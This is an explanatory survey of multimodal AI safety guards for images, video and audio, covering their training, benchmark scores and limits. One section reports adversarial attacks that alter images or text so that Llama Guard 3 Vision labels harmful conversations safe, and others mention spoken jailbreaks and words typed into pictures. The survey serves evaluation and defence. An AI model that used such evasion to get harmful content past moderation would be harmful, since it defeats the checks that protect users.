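*Llama Guard 3 Vision* (Chi, Karn and colleagues, 2024) discusses a milder case, in which a user asks "how do I buy this" about a picture of several objects. Suppose the picture shows a toaster and a box of prescription sleeping pills on a kitchen table. A text guard receives only the question, and an image guard receives only the photograph, so both correctly classify their input as safe. A guard that processes both can detect that the user may want to buy the pills without a prescription, although the user may mean the toaster instead.

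The main model's reply shows whether the exchange is harmful. The exchange is harmless if the reply lists shops that sell toasters, but harmful if it names a website that sells the pills without a prescription. Chi and colleagues therefore recommend checking the reply in such cases. On their test set, Llama Guard 3 Vision caught 91.6% of harmful replies and wrongly flagged 1.6% of harmless ones. It caught only 62.3% of harmful prompts and wrongly flagged 5.2% of harmless ones.

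### How Llama Guard 4 works

Llama Guard 4, which Meta released in 2025, reads text and several images together. It has 12 billion parameters and replaces two earlier guards, one for text and one for text with a single image. The prompt follows the original Llama Guard format, with each image placed in the turn where the user sent it. The guard divides an image into tiles of 336 by 336 pixels and adds a scaled-down copy of the whole image to capture both the details and the overall scene.

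Meta's *Llama Guard 4 12B* explains how the company made the guard by pruning a larger mixture-of-experts model, Llama 4 Scout. In Scout's expert layers, one shared block of parameters processes every token, and a router also sends each token to one of 16 other blocks. Meta removed the router and the 16 blocks and kept the shared one, which left a model small enough to run on a single graphics processor.

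Meta then trained this smaller model as a guard, with no further general training. The data came from the two earlier guards, plus new examples in other languages and examples with several images, usually two to five. Text-only examples outnumbered those with images by about three to one.

The guard has 14 categories. Thirteen come from the MLCommons list:

- violent crimes, non-violent crimes, sex-related crimes and child sexual exploitation
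- indiscriminate weapons, hate, suicide and self-harm, and sexual content
- defamation, privacy, intellectual property, specialised advice and elections

The remaining category, abuse of code-running tools, applies only to text.

According to Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, Llama Guard 4 is not meant for judging an image without text, and text accompanying an image should be in English. It also does not support images made with generative AI, so it is a poor choice for checking the output of an image generator.

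### Llama Guard 4's recall on text and images

Meta tested the guard on replies, using its own test data. The last column compares the guard with the Llama Guard 3 model for the same kind of input.

| Conversation | Recall | False positive rate | F1 | Change in recall, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English text | 69% | 11% | 0.61 | +4 |
| Text in seven other languages | 43% | 3% | 0.51 | −2 |
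| One image | 41% | 9% | 0.38 | +10 |
| Several images | 61% | 9% | 0.52 | +20 |

Llama Guard 4 misses 31% of harmful replies in English text conversations and 59% in conversations with one image. Its recall in other languages is almost as low as with one image, but it flags very few harmless replies in those languages. A lower threshold might therefore catch some of the harmful replies it misses there without flagging too many harmless ones. With one image, it already flags 9% of harmless replies, so it is worse at telling harmful replies from harmless ones than it is in other languages.

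If one reply in 100 were harmful, about 4% of Llama Guard 4's flags in single-image conversations would be correct, compared with 6% for English text and 13% for text in other languages.

The tests with several images used different conversations from the single-image tests, so their higher recall does not show that extra images help. The 20-point improvement also overstates Llama Guard 4's advantage, because Llama Guard 3 Vision accepts only one image and Meta gave it just the last one in each prompt.

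These figures depend heavily on the test. Subtracting the improvements from the table gives Llama Guard 3 Vision a recall of 31% and an F1 of 0.30 on single-image conversations. In Meta's 2024 test, the same guard had a recall of 91.6% and an F1 of 0.938. Meta's equal weighting of categories in the newer test cannot explain the drop, because the guard's worst category in 2024 still had an F1 of 0.698. The newer conversations must have been much harder, or Meta labelled them by a different standard. Neither result reliably predicts how a guard will perform in a particular product.

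### Llama Guard 3 Vision and pictures without text

Llama Guard 3 Vision, an 11-billion-parameter model from November 2024, was Meta's first guard for conversations about images. Meta trained it on 22,500 prompts with images and 40,034 examples that also included a reply, which people or a much larger Llama model had labelled. Its privacy rule is stricter than the one for text. If a user asks who a real person in a photograph is, the guard should flag any reply that tries to identify them, even if the name is wrong.

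The guard hardly works on pictures without a conversation. When Zhu, Wen and colleagues gave it such pictures, it labelled every one safe. Its F1 on three test sets was therefore zero, although its accuracy averaged 64.2% because most of the pictures were harmless. Liu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) measured an F1 of 0.005 on a different set of pictures in *GuardReasoner-VL*. Meta trained the guard to judge what people and chatbots write about images, so a service that also needs to screen uploaded pictures needs another guard.

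### ShieldGemma 2: one image and one rule

*ShieldGemma 2* (2025) describes Google's image guard, a model with 4 billion parameters that judges a single image against a single rule, without any conversation. It can check both images that users upload and images that a model generates. The default rules cover sexually explicit content, dangerous content, and violence or gore. Developers can write other rules, but Google did not train the guard specifically for them.

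ShieldGemma 2 scores an image as the first ShieldGemma scores a text, by comparing the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". The full formula for both guards includes a constant α that draws uncertain scores towards 0.5. In its simplest form:

score = (P(Yes) + α) / (P(Yes) + P(No) + 2α)

In the earlier example, where "Yes" had a probability of 0.30 and "No" 0.10, an α of 0.1 would lower the score from 0.75 to 0.67.

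For training, Google generated about 10,000 images per rule and selected 120,000 real ones from the web. A Gemini model labelled them. Google also generated deliberately borderline images, which raised F1 by more than two points for danger and violence.

Google tested the guard on roughly 500 synthetic images per rule. LlavaGuard is another open image guard, which the team tested under Google's rules.

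| Rule | ShieldGemma 2, F1 | LlavaGuard, F1 | GPT-4o mini, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexually explicit | 0.886 | 0.800 | 0.803 |
| Dangerous | 0.937 | 0.858 | 0.910 |
| Violence or gore | 0.850 | 0.570 | 0.573 |

ShieldGemma 2's false positive rate is about 8% to 10%, calculated from the published precision, recall and share of harmful images. The team also relabelled 603 images from UnsafeBench, a public test set, under its own rules. On these images, ShieldGemma 2 wrongly flagged 11.3% under the danger rule and 4.1% under the violence rule. Its F1 for sexual content was only 0.642, although it still beat the other models. These error rates would be far too high for automatic blocking on a service where nearly all pictures are harmless, unless the developer raised the threshold.

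### GuardReasoner-VL: reasoning before the verdict

GuardReasoner-VL writes out its reasoning before it labels the prompt and the reply. It comes in versions of 3 and 7 billion parameters and accepts text, an image or both. Liu and colleagues trained it on 123,096 examples with reasoning written by GPT-4o. Just over half contained only text, and 13,267 contained only an image.

They then trained the guard with reinforcement learning on about 12,000 hard examples. Some examples merged the pictures and texts of two inputs and were labeled harmful if either input was. This taught the guard to find a harmful part among harmless material. Correct verdicts received a reward of zero, and wrong ones received a penalty that shrank as the reasoning got longer, so the guard learned to reason for longer about cases it might get wrong. In an "Eco" version, the penalty stops shrinking much sooner. This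 version wrote 180 tokens per verdict instead of 208, and its average F1 fell from 0.783 to 0.772.

The table shows F1 scores on 3,295 pictures and on SPA-VL, a test with 3,282 picture-question pairs. The team built the guard on Qwen2.5-VL, a general model.

| Model | Pictures alone | SPA-VL, prompts | SPA-VL, replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation service | 0.444 | 0.630 | 0.472 |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | 0.005 | 0.549 | 0.414 |
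| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 0.439 | 0.660 | 0.600 |
| GuardReasoner-VL 7B | 0.708 | 0.856 | 0.732 |

GuardReasoner-VL had an advantage because it trained on the other four fifths of the collection the test pictures came from, and on SPA-VL's training examples.

To measure how much reasoning contributes to the improvement, Zhu, Wen and colleagues trained one copy of their guard, OmniGuard, on labels alone and another on labels with explanations. The explanations raised F1 by only 1.2 to 2.1 points on text, images, video and audio separately. The benefit was clearer on tests that paired text with video or with audio, where training on labels alone made the guard less accurate than the untrained model, while training with explanations made it more accurate. Reasoning is therefore most useful when the guard has to connect two parts that each look harmless.

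*SingGuard* (2026), from Ant Group, presents a guard that reads the developer's policy along with the text and images. In its hybrid mode, the guard first gives a one-word verdict and compares the probabilities of "safe" and "unsafe". It reasons through the policy rule by rule only if the verdict's relative probability is below a threshold. With a threshold of 0.9, for example, a verdict at 0.97 would stand, but one at 0.70 would lead to the longer check.

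A guard trained this way may invent reasons for its first answer. To counter this, the team excluded the opening word from the reinforcement learning update and rewarded only what followed. On examples whose correct label depended on a newly supplied rule, the guard was right 74.2% of the time in reasoning mode, compared with 64.7% for the general model Qwen3-VL-8B.

### Guards that also cover video and sound

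Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) extended the reasoning approach to video and audio in *GuardReasoner-Omni*. They trained guards of 3 and 7 billion parameters on 181,000 examples. The table gives average F1 scores for prompts over 24 test sets, with larger sets counting for more. The image and video columns include prompts that combine images or video with text.

| Model | Text | Images | Video | Audio |
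|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.628 | 0.388 | 0.527 | – |
| GuardReasoner-VL 7B | 0.800 | 0.761 | 0.690 | – |
| Qwen3-Omni, a general model | 0.769 | 0.474 | 0.454 | 0.836 |
| GuardReasoner-Omni 7B | 0.820 | 0.924 | 0.812 | 0.860 |

GuardReasoner-Omni is the strongest overall, but it was trained on data from many of the same sources as the test sets, including all three image-only sets and several of the video and audio sets. Its results on unfamiliar material are weaker. On FVC, a collection of real and debunked videos that was not among its training sources, it had an F1 of 0.691 but an accuracy of only 57%. SafeWatch, a guard built for video, reached 80% accuracy.

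Llama Guard 4 does not accept video, so the team gave it 16 evenly spaced frames and flagged the video if the guard flagged any of them. This method can multiply false alarms. If a guard wrongly flagged 9% of frames and its errors were independent, it would flag 78% of harmless videos. But Llama Guard 4 flagged few videos in UCF-Crime, a set of surveillance footage, and its F1 there was 0.08. That result is weak evidence of how well it works in its intended use, because its policy covers what people and chatbots say, and the footage has no words. On a test that pairs videos with text, its F1 was 0.770.

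Separate frames also lose the order of events. Zhu, Liu and colleagues point out that a video showing how to assemble a dangerous device may contain no frame that is harmful on its own. Sampled frames may also miss a brief event. *SafeLens* (2026) describes a video guard that uses between 2 and 20 frames per video, at most one per second. On a test of AI-generated videos, its average accuracy over the categories was 76.7%. It did well on sexual content (92.3%) but recognised only 65.7% of violent videos and 78.4% of safe ones.

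Developers may not need huge training sets for every kind of input. Zhu, Wen and colleagues trained versions of OmniGuard that each left out text, images, video or audio, then tested each version on the kind it had not trained on. The average F1 was 0.794, compared with 0.818 on kinds of input the guard had trained on. But some of this transfer is easy, since one of the audio tests consists of written prompts read aloud by a computer.

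### Altered images, typed words and disguised speech

An attacker can change an image's pixels so that a guard misjudges it, even though the image looks much the same to a person. Chi and colleagues tested such attacks on Llama Guard 3 Vision with 100 harmful conversations that included images, and ran a similar test of altered text on another 100. The attacks relied on full access to the guard's parameters, which is realistic because Meta publishes them.

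| What the attack altered | What the guard judged | Harmful items labelled safe, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image, slightly | Prompt | 21% | 70% |
| Image, without limit | Prompt | 21% | 82% |
| Image, slightly | Reply | 6% | 22% |
| Image, without limit | Reply | 6% | 27% |
| User's text | Prompt | 4% | 72% |
| User's text | Reply | 16% | 30% |
| Reply's text | Reply | 16% | 75% |

Judging the reply is much more robust when the attacker can alter only the prompt. The attack in the last row is less likely, because the attacker would have to make the main model write the altered text. The image attacks also required the attacker to know the harmful reply in advance, so Chi and colleagues consider the results an upper limit on how vulnerable the guard is in practice. They recommend checking both prompts and replies. Meta warns that such attacks may work on Llama Guard 4 but gives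 no measurements.

There is less evidence on harmful words typed into pictures. *ShieldGemma 2* states that its guard does not cover harm from text laid over an image. The benchmark released with *SingGuard* includes attacks that use typed text, but a guard's average score on the benchmark does not show how well it handles those attacks. A service could extract the words from each picture and send them to a text guard, but this would miss cases where the words are harmful only because of the picture around them.

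Published results for speech conflict. Zhu, Liu and colleagues report an F1 of 0.998 for Qwen3-Omni on Jailbreak-AudioBench, a set of spoken jailbreaks. *AudioGuard* (Kang, Fang and Li, 2026) reports an accuracy of only 68.2% for the same model on the same benchmark. The teams may have used different instructions or different parts of the benchmark. Either way, a near-perfect score on this benchmark is weak evidence that a guard can withstand disguised speech.

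Clean computer-generated speech is probably easier for guards to classify than ordinary speech. OmniGuard's larger version had an F1 of 0.878 on prompts read aloud by a computer, but only 0.437 on the English part of MuTox, a collection of speech labelled for toxicity. GuardReasoner-Omni scored at most 0.454 on MuTox, even though it was trained on MuTox data.

### Transcribing speech or judging the sound directly

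A service can transcribe speech for a text guard or send the recording to a model that processes audio. Transcription lets developers reuse a text guard, but it discards tone of voice, background noises and the speaker's identity.

AudioGuard combines the two approaches. One part transcribes the recording and scores the text for harms such as fraud or harassment. The developers trained this part on text they had converted to speech and then transcribed, so that it could tolerate transcription errors. The other part scores the sound itself for cues such as gunfire, a child's voice or a public figure's voice. Rules then combine the scores. For example, a rule might block a recording if the score for a public figure's voice is at least 0.8 and the score for misinformation is at least 0.6. It would not block the same words from an unknown person whose voice scored 0.1.

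Kang and colleagues compared AudioGuard with general models that judged the recordings directly. Their benchmark has more than 10,000 recordings in 17 languages. A verdict on speech counted as correct only if the model got both the voice and the content right. The fourth column is the unweighted average of scores on four benchmarks made by other teams.

| System | Speech | Sounds without speech | Other teams' benchmarks | Seconds per recording |
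|---|---|---|---|---|
| AudioGuard | 83.2% | 87.6% | 87.6% | 1.4 |
| Gemini 3 | 35.7% | 74.9% | 83.6% | 3.2 |
| GPT-Audio | 28.9% | 72.0% | 82.3% | 2.5 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 24.5% | 60.7% | 70.3% | 1.8 |
| Gemma 3n | 19.4% | 37.9% | 66.7% | 0.8 |

AudioGuard beats Gemini 3 by 47.5 points on its developers' own speech test, but by only about four points on other teams' benchmarks. In the speech test, the general models often recognised harmful words but failed to identify the voice, a task AudioGuard's developers had trained it to do.

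The comparison also exaggerates how often transcripts fail. The benchmark includes harmful recordings only if ordinary transcript-based moderation had not flagged them, so it leaves out the cases that a text guard handles well. AudioGuard's own text guard judged spoken content correctly 93.6% of the time. A transcript therefore seems good enough for detecting harm in the words, but harm in the voice or the sound needs a separate detector.

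On recordings made with a commercial voice generator, AudioGuard reportedly judged the sound correctly 79.0% of the time, and both sound and content correctly 89.0% of the time. If the joint figure requires both judgements to be correct, it cannot be higher than the figure for sound alone, so the published result cannot be right as described.

The delays are not directly comparable either. AudioGuard ran on the team's own graphics processor, while the times for Gemini 3 and GPT-Audio include sending the recording over the internet. Judging sound directly is not always slower, since Gemma 3n was faster than AudioGuard, though far less accurate. Comparable measurements are lacking for images, where a caption would replace the transcript. If the caption left out the box of pills on the kitchen table, a text guard would have no sign of harm to detect.

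### Video and speech as they happen

A guard for generated video can stop a harmful stream before it finishes, as a streaming text guard does with a reply. *Budgeted Safety Verification for Streaming Video Generation* (2026) tests a cascade in which a lightweight guard selects the chunks of video that a slower model checks. Generating and checking a stream took 5.71 seconds on average, of which the slower model used 0.56 seconds. The slower model used 1.85 seconds when it checked every chunk, and an ordinary image guard that checked 16 frames per second used 4.55 seconds.

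Without any guard, a stream took 8.67 seconds. The guarded streams took less time only because the system stopped the harmful ones early, so generating a harmless video would not be faster. The cascade wrongly stopped one of 225 harmless streams, compared with four when the slower model checked everything, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

Live camera footage is harder because events continue while the guard processes them. *PaSBench-Video* (2026) tests how well general models warn people about physical hazards, which is a different task from guarding a conversation but has similar demands on speed. Each check had to finish within 0.3 seconds, but the fastest model, GPT-5.4 mini, typically took 3.5 seconds. Monitoring one camera for a day with the most expensive model would cost about $12,000.

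Live speech has the same problem on a smaller scale. Users would notice if a voice assistant held back each reply for the 1.4 seconds AudioGuard needs. AudioGuard's tests used finished recordings, so they do not show how early in a sentence a guard could intervene or what happens when people interrupt each other.

### Where test data are scarce

Image safety benchmarks are now large, but few cover cases in which a harmless picture and a harmless text combine into a harmful request. *SingGuard* compares nine benchmarks for images or images with text. By the team's count, only its own benchmark fully covers such cases, and one other does so partly. UnsafeBench has 2,040 test items, MM-SafetyBench 5,040 and JailBreakV-28K 28,000. The SingGuard benchmark has 56,340 items, of which 40,663 are images and 2,000 test newly supplied rules. About 68% of the items outside the rule test are harmless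 but sensitive, such as medical or artistic pictures, so the benchmark is more useful than most for measuring false positives. But Ant Group built both the benchmark and the guard, and AI models checked the labels.

Tests of more complicated combinations are rarer still. Zhu, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their data mostly contain one kind of input, or text paired with one other kind. A user who speaks over a video while typing a question combines three. Meta tested Llama Guard 4 mostly on prompts with about three images and cautions that results may differ with many more.

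Llama Guard 4's largest gap is conversations with several turns. It accepts images in any turn, but Meta's published results do not include a separate figure for long conversations with images. In the text-only harm amplification study, more than half of the malicious conversations with Llama-3.1-8B still produced harmful content when Llama Guard 4 checked the prompts and replies. Images would give a user another way to spread a harmful request over several turns, such as by sending a picture early and asking about "the second one" much later.
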